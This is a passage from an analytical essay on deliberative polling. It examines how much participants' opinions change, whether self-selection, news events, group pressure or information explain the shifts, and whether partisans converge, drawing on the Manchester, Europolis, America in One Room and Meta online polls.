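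*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, puts 139 issues from 21 polls on the 0–1 scale. The polls had 5,736 participants in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. Ignoring direction, the average net change was 0.092 (a little over a third of a step on a five-point question), and the average gross change was 0.203 (about four-fifths of a step).

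They give an example of what such numbers can mean. Suppose 20% of participants move from neutral to "agree", another 20% move from neutral to "strongly agree", and 24% move from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". The net change is

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.09

and the gross change, which adds the last term instead of subtracting it, is 0.21. So a net change of 0.09 can come from a group in which nearly two-thirds of people gave a different answer. Manchester's changes were only about half as large as the average in these polls.

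Somewhat more than half of the individual opinion change therefore cancels out. In Althaus's imputations, about half cancelled out, although he used a slightly different measure, the change in each person's probability of favouring a policy.

Some of the gross change isn't real, because people's answers vary a little even when they haven't changed their minds. Suppose each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors and real changes both follow a bell curve. The real gross change would then be about 0.17 instead of 0.203. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, it would be about 0.11. Errors matter much less for net change, because they mostly cancel across participants.

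People who discussed political proposals with chatbots in Hewitt and colleagues' study moved by an average of 0.094 on this scale, less than half as much. But they gave their second answers soon after their first, when many could probably still remember them. So the effects of a weekend and a ten-minute conversation probably differ by less than these numbers do.

Voting intentions can change more than opinions on policy do. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a poll held just before the 1997 British election, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 points and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20. In a poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, support for a republic rose by 16 points. The share of participants who understood how the prime minister could dismiss the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%.

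In a Danish poll in 2000 on whether to adopt the euro, deliberation gave nearly everyone an opinion but would hardly have changed the result. Involve reports that support rose from 45% to 56%, while Fishkin and Luskin say there was no appreciable change in how people intended to vote. These reports are compatible because opposition also rose, from 37% to 43%, as the share who took neither side fell from 18% to 1%. Among people who did take a side, support was 55% before the event and 57% after. Fishkin and Luskin think voting intentions changed little because Danes had already held six referendums on European questions and knew a lot about them.

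### Do opinions move in a common direction?

Some critics think deliberation is a way of getting people to agree with the organisers. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote the American judge Richard Posner, who suspected that many advocates of deliberation really wanted "to change specific political outcomes".

After the Manchester deliberative poll on crime, The Independent's editorial *Knowledge can change minds* described a shift away from many of the Conservative government's policies, such as locking up more offenders and weakening the right to silence. But participants also put more faith in firm school discipline and in parents teaching children right from wrong. When choosing the three most effective ways of reducing crime from a list of six, they ranked cutting unemployment and poverty much lower than before. On these questions, they moved towards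 views many conservatives held.

Participants in a 2023 American poll on voting rules also moved in both directions. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an interview with the organisers, Fishkin says Republicans' views on voting rights for people with felony convictions changed by a large and surprising amount. Democrats became more willing to accept what had been Republican ideas, including paper records that voters can check and audits of random samples of ballots.

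| Subject | Poll | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Britain, 1994 | Towards less prison and shorter sentences; no change on the death penalty or tougher prisons |
| Suspects' rights | Britain, 1994 | Mostly towards stronger protection |
| Causes of crime | Britain, 1994 | Towards family, school and television; away from unemployment and poverty |
| Party choice | Britain, 1997 | From both main parties to the Liberal Democrats |
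| Head of state | Australia, 1999 | Towards a republic |
| Euro | Denmark, 2000 | From undecided to both sides |
| Voting rights | United States, 2023 | Republicans towards votes for people with felony convictions |
| Election security | United States, 2023 | Democrats towards audits and paper records |
| Electoral systems | United States, 2023 | Towards ranked-choice voting and non-partisan redistricting |
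| Electoral College | United States, 2023 | Parties remained far apart |

Opinion changes on one subject would be hard to predict from those on another. Even within a subject, people can move to the left on one question and to the right on another.

Gastil and colleagues looked more systematically at whether deliberation moves people to the left. They collected 65 statements on which average opinion had changed significantly, from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. The statements covered subjects including the economy, crime, national sovereignty, the environment and energy. Coders who didn't know the purpose of the study rated how liberal or conservative each statement was. The correlation between a statement's rating and its change in support was 0.02, so the more liberal statements showed almost no tendency to gain more support.

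The coders also rated the statements on other values. Support tended to rise for cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders over a purely national view (correlation of 0.21). The correlations for egalitarian and collectivist statements were 0.17 and 0.11. There was no significant pattern for sustainability.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much support changed, and it was statistically significant in a one-sided test but wouldn't have been in a two-sided one. The correlation for collectivism is weaker still, at 0.11. Gastil and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.09 for it, but a correlation of that size among 65 statements would normally have a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.19, so either the correlation or the *p*-value may be a misprint.

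The patterns were clearer for the 25 statements about how the world works, such as the claim that free trade creates jobs. For these, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. However, Gastil and colleagues decided to separate these statements only after seeing their first results, and 25 is a small number. If the pattern is real, deliberation may change people's beliefs about how the world works in a fairly consistent direction, but change which policies they want less consistently.

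With 65 statements, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more. A strong general drift to the left or right is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a mild one.

### Who accepts the invitation?

About 74% of the people selected for the Manchester poll agreed to the first interview, and 35% of those came to the event, so only about a quarter of the original sample took part. If people who accept such invitations differ from people who decline them, the result may not show what the whole public would think.

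The organisers reply that participants differ only slightly from the interviewees who stayed at home. Luskin and colleagues compared the two groups on 102 questions about their background, experiences, knowledge and views, and found statistically significant differences on 14, when about five would be expected by chance. Participants were a little more favourable to legalising soft drugs and to narrowing the income gap, but the two groups had similar views on nearly all the questions about crime.

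Participants differed from nonparticipants mainly in what they knew. On five of the eight factual questions, they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer. Fishkin and Luskin found much the same in later polls, where participants were usually a bit older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who declined.

Luskin and colleagues argue that having too many well-informed people in the sample probably makes a poll understate the effect of deliberation, because those people have less to learn. But in Gilens's experiments, facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics. If well-informed people also get more out of briefings and experts, the sample will change its opinions more than the public would.

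A first interview can show whether two groups start with the same opinions, but not whether they would respond to new information in the same way. Some people may attend because they enjoy hearing other views and are unusually willing to change their own. If the people who stayed at home in 1994 would not have changed their minds at all, even if they had attended, the drop of 0.06 in support for punishment among participants would mean a drop of only 0.02 among everyone interviewed. This extreme case is surely too pessimistic, but comparing starting opinions cannot rule it out.

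Ohio State University (2024) describes a study that partly avoids this problem, although it examined an online town hall about policing, not a deliberative poll. Researchers gave background information to 3,500 people in England and Wales and invited them to the event, and about 1,300 came. They surveyed the invited group and a control group before and after. If researchers choose at random whom to invite, they can compare everyone they invited, including those who never came, with everyone they didn't. Differences between people who accept and people who decline then can't bias the result. But non-attenders dilute the effect, so the study needs a much larger sample.

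### Would opinions have changed anyway?

The Manchester poll had no control group, so its results could in principle reflect a news event that changed public opinion on crime. Luskin and colleagues think this is very unlikely, because no obvious event of that kind occurred between the two surveys. A news story also seems unlikely to have changed views on so many separate questions, from the right to silence to arming the police.

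Later polls provide better evidence. For an American poll in 1996, the organisers surveyed a separate random sample and re-interviewed some of the people who had stayed at home. Most of the significant changes among participants remained after the organisers allowed for changes in these groups. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 poll, the control group's opinions on the issues had hardly changed by the end of the event, Fishkin told Salon. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, followed up the poll about a year later.

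These control groups are good enough to show that the news didn't cause most of the changes. But the organisers didn't randomly assign people to attend or stay at home, so participants and controls may differ in ways that affect how their opinions develop. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the event changed people's minds.

A few persuasive speakers who happened to be in the room are unlikely to explain the changes in opinion. The best evidence comes from eight polls that American electricity companies sponsored between 1996 and 1998, mostly in Texas. The organisers asked almost identical questions about future energy supply each time, and the results were broadly similar everywhere, even though the participants were different and the experts only partly the same.

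### Which results do organisers publish?

Nearly all the evidence on how much opinions change in deliberative polls comes from the people who invented the method. Fishkin and Luskin ran a university centre that received fees from the "Deliberative Polling" trademark and used them to pay for research. They disclose this, and say the trademark was needed to ensure that events using the name met certain standards. This arrangement makes independent access to the data more important, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

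When Gastil and colleagues did their study, the raw data from deliberative polls were not public, and the organisers' website listed only the questions on which opinion had changed significantly. Nobody could use the site to work out how often opinion stays the same or how large the average change is.

A list of only the significant changes can overstate how much opinions changed on average. In the Manchester results, which Luskin and colleagues published in full, the average change was 0.21 points across all 46 five-point questions. Across the 31 questions on which the change was significant, it was 0.28 points, about a third higher.

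Summaries can also omit whole polls. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, more than 50 deliberative polls had been held by 2008, of which eleven were national and face-to-face. Fishkin's count of 58 indices covers nine national polls, so it leaves out most of the polls held by then.

*Deliberative Distortions?* partly answers this objection. Its 21 polls include local and online events, and its averages include issues on which opinion didn't change significantly. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that these polls aren't a random sample of places or subjects, and say only that they hope the set is large and varied enough. The 0.09 figure is a reasonable estimate of the typical net change in polls like these, but the average for all deliberative polls could well be lower if organisers are quicker to analyse the ones in which opinion moved.

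## What changes minds in deliberation, information or the group?

At the Manchester poll, one participant may have become less keen on prison because she learned how many people Britain already locks up, and another because his group looked uncomfortable when he asked for longer sentences. Only the first change is good evidence of an informed preference, but as with the chatbot conversations, we can't tell the two apart from the final answers.

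Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that supporters of deliberation can't conclude that it improves people's opinions just because the theory is attractive and opinions change in practice. That conclusion follows only if the changes come about as the theory describes, through people sharing their perspectives and weighing arguments. If conformity or social power causes the changes, deliberation could magnify social inequality.

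Some influence from other people is reasonable. Someone who has been in prison can tell the group things that the booklet leaves out, and it often makes sense to listen to a person who knows more. Influence is worrying when it would work just as well for a bad argument as for a good one.

### What each cause predicts

Each possible cause of opinion change in a deliberative poll should affect different people at different times.

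| Possible cause | Who should move | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | People who knew little and read the booklet | Before the event |
| Expert answers | People in every group, especially those who found the experts useful | During the panels |
| Arguments from other participants | People who heard good arguments against their view | During group discussions |
| Pressure to conform | People far from their group's average | During group discussions, perhaps reversing at home |
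| Influence of advantaged members | Women and poorer or less educated people, towards the views of men and richer or better-educated people | During group discussions |
| Being surveyed twice | Everyone, including people who stay at home | By the second survey |

These predictions overlap because a person far from her group's average both feels the most pressure to conform and hears the most arguments against her view.

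### How much changes before the discussion?

Most before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effects of preparation from those of the event. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed Europolis, a 2009 poll that brought 348 people from across the European Union to a hotel outside Brussels for three days of discussion about immigration and climate change. The organisers interviewed participants four times, at recruitment in April, on arrival in late May, at the end of the event and in August. By the arrival interview, participants had received briefing materials but had not yet joined any discussions.

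The table shows their average answers on scales from 0 to 10. The last column gives the share of the total change, from April to the end of the event, that had already happened by the time they arrived.

| Measure | April | Arrival | End | August | Share before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 53% |
| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 63% |
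| Climate action over economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 54% |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 53% |

More than half of the change on every measure came before the discussions, so group pressure in the room can't have caused it. But the booklet may not have caused all of it either. People who expect to spend a weekend discussing climate change may follow the news more closely or talk to their families about it. A European election campaign was also under way.

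A control group of 729 people could have helped separate these causes, but interviewers spoke to them only in April and August. Their views on immigration barely changed between those months, but their support for climate action rose by 0.24 points, more than half the 0.42-point rise among participants before they arrived.

The 53% figure for views on immigration is especially uncertain. Sanders's *p*-value for the rise of 0.32 points between April and August implies a standard error of about 0.1, so the rise of 0.09 before arrival could easily be chance. The average also rose by 0.15 after everyone had gone home, when we would have expected it to fall if people had only been going along with their group.

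In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears evidence and then discusses it. Jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier write that some critics even claim private reflection changes minds more than debate does.

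The order of events makes it hard to judge whether information or the group changes minds. If either reading or talking would have changed jurors' minds, the change would be attributed to whichever came first.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, dealt with the problem by randomly varying what people discussed first. Their poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered an airport expansion and the sharing of revenue between the city and surrounding towns. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the airport. After the first session, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing on both subjects, but each had formally discussed only one. Any difference between their opinions at that point should therefore come from the session or from chance.

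The sessions accounted for most of the change in views on revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. They changed views about the airport less, probably because people had already heard and talked a lot about it. But only 133 people took part, with fewer than 70 in each half, so some of the difference between the two issues may be due to chance.

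The New Haven study is the best evidence that reading alone doesn't explain the changes. It doesn't show which part of the sessions changed people's views, because formal sessions in deliberative polls normally include expert panels as well as group discussion.

### Do people who learn more change more?

If information changes minds, we might expect the people who learn most to change their views most. At Europolis, Sanders didn't find that gains in knowledge were an important part of deliberation's effect on opinions, though he notes that several earlier studies by Fishkin and Luskin found they were.

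He tested five explanations for the changes there, including that people who attend are unusually willing to change their minds. He weighted participants to match the control group in gender, education and interest in politics. The estimated effect of the event on views about immigration barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.41 points. Differences in those traits are therefore an unlikely explanation, but open-mindedness itself could still matter, as in Manchester.

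To test the other four, he compared participants with each other:

- **Learning:** how much a person's score improved on a six-question quiz.
- **Quality of discussion:** how highly the members of her group rated it on average.
- **Conformity:** how far above or below her group's average she started.
- **Arguments:** how useful she found the documents, experts, politicians and informal conversations.

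Sanders tested whether these measures predicted changes in eight attitudes, four about immigration and climate change and four about the European Union. He counts 72 estimates, although his tables appear to contain 64. Only four were statistically significant, and one of those had the wrong sign. Chance alone would produce three or four. Gains in knowledge didn't significantly predict any of the eight changes.

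The results changed little when he used people's final knowledge instead of their gains, or when he let the effect of learning depend on factors such as the quality of the discussion.

These tests could easily miss real effects. As the earlier example showed, a fairly reliable knowledge scale can measure change very unreliably, and this one has only six questions. The test for conformity is weak too. Sanders controls for each person's starting opinion, so the test relies entirely on differences between the starting averages of 25 groups. If those averages were similar, even strong pressure to conform would be hard to detect.

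Sanders also tested only whether learning moved people in a particular direction, so opposite movements could have cancelled out.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, avoided this last problem by measuring how far people's opinions moved, regardless of direction. He studied an online deliberative poll held before the 2004 American presidential primaries. On eight of its nine opinion questions, how much people learned was not significantly related to how much their opinions changed. On the ninth, people who learned more changed less.

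However, 24 of the 31 knowledge questions were about where the candidates stood. Someone who learns that a candidate supports free trade learns little about what free trade does. Westwood also looked at questions about the issues themselves and again found no relationship. He suggests that people already had firm views on subjects such as the Iraq war, whereas many deliberative polls deal with policies that participants know little about.

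Together, the two studies cast serious doubt on the idea that the participants whose quiz scores improve most also change their views most. They are weaker evidence about the effect of information in general, because a participant may learn the one fact that matters to her and change her mind completely without improving her score.

### Do groups push people into line?

People often seek approval and avoid disagreement. If that drives their opinions, the views of a group's members should become more alike. The group may also become more extreme, because its members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. If confident, high-status people do most of the persuading, the group should move towards their views.

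Luskin and colleagues looked for all three patterns in the 21 deliberative polls described earlier. They treated one small group's opinions on one issue as a single case. Each group discussed only the issues in its own poll, so the 372 groups and 139 issues gave 2,601 cases.

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be a group's average opinion before and after the event, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of its members' opinions.

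- **Homogenization** is *s*₁ − *s*₂. It is positive if members' opinions became more alike.
- **Polarization** here means movement towards the nearer end of the scale, not a wider gap between parties. It is *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the group started above 0.5, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ if it started below.
- **Domination** is movement in the direction of the advantaged members' starting average. It is *m*₂ − *m*₁ if that average was above the whole group's, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ if it was below.

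Suppose a group's average rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so polarization is 0.05. If the men in the group started at 0.70, domination by men is also 0.05. If they started at 0.50, domination by men is −0.05, because the group moved away from them.

Luskin and colleagues classified men, people with above-median education and people with above-median income as advantaged. They also looked at people with all three advantages.

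| Pattern | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 44.7% to 48.5% across all four kinds of advantage | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | As above | −0.013 |
| Domination by the better off | As above | Less than 0.0005 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | As above | −0.015 |

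Members of a group came to hold more similar views somewhat more often than not, but the change was small. The average reduction in standard deviation was less than 0.015, which is the reduction in a group of 20 with a typical spread of opinion if one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1.0 to 0.9. Groups moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it.

Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other. When Luskin and colleagues looked at gender, education and income separately, the advantaged moved slightly further.

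These effects are small compared with the average net change of 0.092 in the same polls, so people weren't simply keeping their old opinions. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They expect social pressure to produce all three patterns in well over half of cases. Weighing the merits should produce each pattern roughly half the time, because starting opinions can be wrong in either direction. Like-minded friends and one-sided news may have made some opinions too extreme, while others may be too moderate because people have never thought about the issue.

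This is strong evidence that polarization and domination by advantaged groups don't explain most of the change. It is weaker evidence that participants were weighing the merits, because averages near zero can hide opposite effects. Pressure to agree could make opinions converge in some groups while good arguments make them diverge in others. Domination by someone who isn't male, rich or well educated would also go undetected.

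The results may not apply to other kinds of event. Luskin and colleagues expect more conformity where groups have to reach a consensus or vote by a show of hands.

### Who persuades whom?

Westwood studied transcripts of what participants in the 2004 poll said to each other. They talked by voice chat in five one-hour sessions and couldn't see each other. The transcripts covered 15 groups with 264 members, who made 2,332 statements about the issues. Coders recorded whether each statement gave reasons and whether the speaker was addressing a particular person. About 89% of the statements to an individual gave some justification, compared with 69% of those to the whole group.

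He counted the justified statements each participant received from more liberal and more conservative members. On all four issues he analysed this way (Iraq, farm and industry subsidies, free trade and protecting American jobs), people who received more statements from liberals moved in a liberal direction. Each extra statement from liberals was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. On three of the issues, statements from conservatives were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction, of 0.06 to 0.10 points.

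Westwood concludes that persuasion by individuals drives most opinion change, but some of the link between the opposing statements people receive and the direction they move would appear even if nobody persuaded anyone. If a woman starts with the most conservative answer, every opposing statement she receives comes from someone more liberal, and any change in her answer, even through carelessness, is in a liberal direction. Westwood's model adjusts for her party and her distance from the group's median, but not for her starting answer.

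Speakers also chose whom to address and may have picked people who already sounded persuadable. A direct, reasoned reply quite plausibly changes minds more than a remark to the whole room, but the estimates probably exaggerate the difference.

Neblo studied groups whose members already knew each other, which let him test whether friendship or respect mattered more. In 1995 he recruited 270 students who lived together at six American universities. They named the people they were friends with, trusted, saw most often and respected for their opinions. They discussed affirmative action, whether gay people should serve in the military, and a flat tax in groups of five without a moderator, and each group made a decision. The students gave their own opinions roughly five weeks before the discussions and five weeks after.

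The number of students who thought affirmative action was always wrong fell from 113 to 68. The number who thought employers could sometimes consider race or gender, as long as merit mattered most, rose from 41 to 92. The second survey was private and took place weeks later, so the students probably weren't just being polite to their groups.

Some of the changes in opinion fit the arguments Neblo heard on the tapes. Many groups compared the ban on gay soldiers with racial segregation in the army, which President Truman ended. Before the discussions, black students were more opposed than white students to letting gay people serve. Afterwards they were, if anything, less opposed. General pressure to conform wouldn't explain why this comparison seemed to affect black students most.

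On both of these issues, students' final opinions were close to those of the group members they respected. Friendship, trust and frequent contact didn't predict opinions once Neblo accounted for the group's decision. Respect predicted opinions more strongly in groups that had better discussions, which suggests that people were listening to what respected members said as well as copying them. Respected members and their admirers may also have changed their minds together after hearing the same argument, though friends would then probably have done so too.

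The tax discussions went worse. Most groups lacked the information they needed, and over a third confused a flat tax with a simpler one. On this issue alone, students with dominant personalities strongly influenced their groups' decisions, and students from racial minorities had less influence than others. However, 78% of students gave the same private answer before and after the discussion, so the dominant students may have swayed group decisions without changing many minds.

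Neblo suggests that social power sways people when they don't know enough to discuss a question properly. If so, besides changing opinions directly, good information makes it harder for someone to win by sounding sure of himself.

### Influence from the event as a whole

Comparing participants or small groups can't detect an influence that affects everyone equally. Suppose the organisers' attitudes moved every group 0.1 points in a liberal direction on every issue. Groups that started on the liberal side would appear to polarize, and the others would appear to moderate. Across many issues, the average polarization could be close to zero, as it was in the 21 polls.

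The organisers of deliberative polls tend to be liberal-minded academics, and Sanders thinks their outlook may influence participants even when they try to be neutral. He raises this possibility for Europolis, where participants became greener and more favourable to immigration. They also came to feel more European and to think better of the European Union, although neither was a main topic of discussion.

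Three days with friendly people from other countries could have the same effect without any influence from the organisers. Sanders also reports that the only earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, on whether Turkey should join, didn't make people noticeably more favourable to the Union. If a pro-European atmosphere were enough, we would expect the same effect there, although that poll included fewer questions about the Union.

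Gastil and colleagues found no general drift to the left in the statements they analysed, which also counts against a strong liberal influence across all polls, though it doesn't rule one out at a particular event. Sanders suggests running events that differ only in their ethos. If opinions moved the same way at both, the organisers' outlook would be an unlikely cause.

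## Do better-informed people agree more?

Some people say that political opponents would agree if they all knew the facts. Others expect the opposite, because a well-informed partisan has more facts to use in arguments. Suppose Democrats' support for a policy averages 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' support averages 3, and everyone then learns a lot more about the policy.

| Outcome | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
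|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Convergence from both sides | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergence in one direction | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Parallel movement | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Divergence | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Each outcome has a different possible explanation. If each party had heard only its own side's arguments, hearing the other side's should bring their views closer together. If both lacked the same fact and would use it the same way, learning it should shift their views in parallel. If a fact matters differently to people with different interests or values, learning it should move their views further apart. Knowledge seems to have this effect on women's and men's views of the law about notifying husbands before an abortion.

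The gap between the parties' averages can also shrink while opinions across the whole group spread out. Suppose two Democrats start at 7 and two Republicans at 3, and afterwards one member of each party is at 10 and the other at 0. Both parties now average 5, so the gap has vanished, but the four people disagree much more than before.

### America in One Room

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares 523 registered voters who completed the weekend event with 844 controls who only answered the survey questions. The participants discussed 47 proposals from presidential candidates and other policymakers, and rated each from 0 to 10.

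The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme answer, with the parties at opposite ends of the scale, and most people who took a side agreed with the extreme members of their own party.

Fishkin and colleagues count 22 of the 26 gaps as narrower after the weekend, although their tables show only three that grew. They count 19 as significant, including the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. Compared with changes among the controls, 20 were significant. Averaging the gaps in their tables gives the following results.

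| Subject | Polarized proposals | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The average gap between the parties shrank by a little under a quarter over the weekend, but they were still three points apart at the end.

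The two parties mostly got closer by moving in the same direction, rather than by meeting in the middle. Their averages moved the same way on 19 of the 26 proposals, though some of these movements were tiny. These include all seven proposals for which the tables mark both parties' changes as significant. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, while Democratic support fell from 3.30 to 2.39. Support for giving every newborn a government bond fell 3.3 points among Democrats and 1.3 among Republicans.

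Some of this convergence may come from the limits of the scale. Support for continuing DACA, the programme that protects people brought to the United States illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61% among Republicans and from 89% to 95% among Democrats, who could have risen by at most 11 points. On the log-odds scale from Althaus's model, the changes are similar, at 1.02 for Republicans and 0.85 for Democrats. But these limits don't explain every case. Republican support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law, fell from 7.52 to 5.72, while Democrats stayed at about 1.9 even though they had room to move either way.

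Partisans who started with the most extreme answers moved towards each other on all 26 proposals. The raw changes exaggerate the effect, because someone who starts at an end of the scale, such as 10, can only move one way. But the effect is probably real, because the participants moved significantly more on every proposal than controls who faced the same limit.

After deliberation, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that weren't extremely polarized.

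Fishkin and colleagues think partisans arrive having heard mainly one side's arguments, and that having to explain their reasons to opponents makes them care more about getting things right. This is the first of the three accounts above, in which each party was missing what the other had heard.

The participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The controls' ratings barely changed. People may accept a good argument more readily from someone they like, but they may also soften their views just to be agreeable. This study can't separate the two effects. The party gap stayed the same when people talked to chatbots instead, which suggests that meeting opponents matters.

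### What happened afterwards?

In July 2020, ten months after the weekend, the organisers asked the policy questions again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin and colleagues combine the answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
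| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The large changes on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had mostly disappeared by July. The small change on health care lasted, but once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to "wash out".

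These averages cover all participants, so they don't show the party gap directly. But during the weekend, people with fairly conservative scores moved left and people with fairly liberal scores moved right. Ten months later, both groups had moved much of the way back, and feelings about the other party had reverted similarly.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for general readers, reports that a year later, participants who began with little interest in politics were more likely than comparable controls to know who controlled the House and Senate. They could have known that and still forgotten the arguments about refugees. Participants had also gone home to a bitter election campaign, in which many probably heard one side's arguments much more often than the other's.

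In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among participants and by 4 among controls. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberation had made people more politically engaged, and that this affected how they voted. The difference was concentrated among people with middling policy scores, especially those without a degree. Such a large effect is hard to interpret because policy views had mostly returned to where they started. Uneven dropout doesn't explain it, since the demographic and party differences between the two groups stayed stable over the year, but some unmeasured difference between people who came to Dallas and people who didn't might explain part of it.

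Changes lasted better in the 2023 poll on voting rules. *America in One Room*, a follow-up report by the organisers at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives results from about three months later. Republican support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions when they are released rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. Over the whole period, support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 43% to 55% among Democrats and from 73% to 77% among Republicans, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 22.

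Support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries rose by similar amounts in both parties over the whole period, from 32% to 38% among Republicans and from 57% to 62% among Democrats. The gap between the parties went from 25 points to 24. Support for keeping the current system of single-member districts fell in both parties, and the gap grew slightly, from 23 points to 26.

The report covers only proposals on which the change lasted, so we can't learn from it how often changes fade. Three months is also much shorter than ten. Still, opinions about how elections are run may last longer because people hear fewer arguments about them after they go home.

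### Do people change places?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, point out that neither the gap nor the spread shows whether individuals have swapped positions. Everyone might move a tenth of the way towards the average, which could be simple conformity, or some supporters might become sceptics while some sceptics become supporters.

They measure this with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the more favourable person in a pair is still the more favourable one afterwards, across every possible pair of people.

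τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer 2, 5 and 8. If all three move up by one point, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If only Ann moves, to 6, she passes Ben but not Cal. Two pairs then keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If answers before and after were unrelated, τ would be about 0. To break ties, the researchers add a small random number to each person's answers, using the same number both times.

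They applied it to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The first, in 2022, covered harassment and safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls in four countries. The organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the surveys, which makes the comparison stronger than in most deliberative polls.

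| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which spread grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |

Participants changed places with one another more than controls did on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. The difference was small, however, with about 62% of pairs of people keeping their order among the 2022 participants and 65% among the controls (the share is (1 + τ)/2). Most of the reshuffling happened without deliberation, presumably because many people had never thought about virtual worlds and gave rather rough answers.

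More reshuffling may mean that people were reconsidering, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. But people who answered at random would reshuffle the most, so a low τ alone can't show that anyone reasoned well.

Controls only answered the survey twice, yet their opinions became more alike on nearly every question. Participants' opinions became more alike on some questions and less alike on others. Without controls, researchers might therefore credit deliberation with convergence that a second survey would have produced anyway. Answering the survey twice could explain some of the slight increase in similarity within small groups in the 21 earlier deliberative polls.

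The same caution applies to *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment in which some people prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with an AI system. After discussion, the distance between the opinions of a group's two most extreme members shrank in all three conditions, and it shrank most among people who had prepared with the AI. As with the partisans who started at 0 or 10, the most extreme answers tend to become less extreme on a second try, so random error could explain some of the narrowing. It doesn't explain why opinions narrowed more in the AI condition than in the others.

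### Justification and novelty

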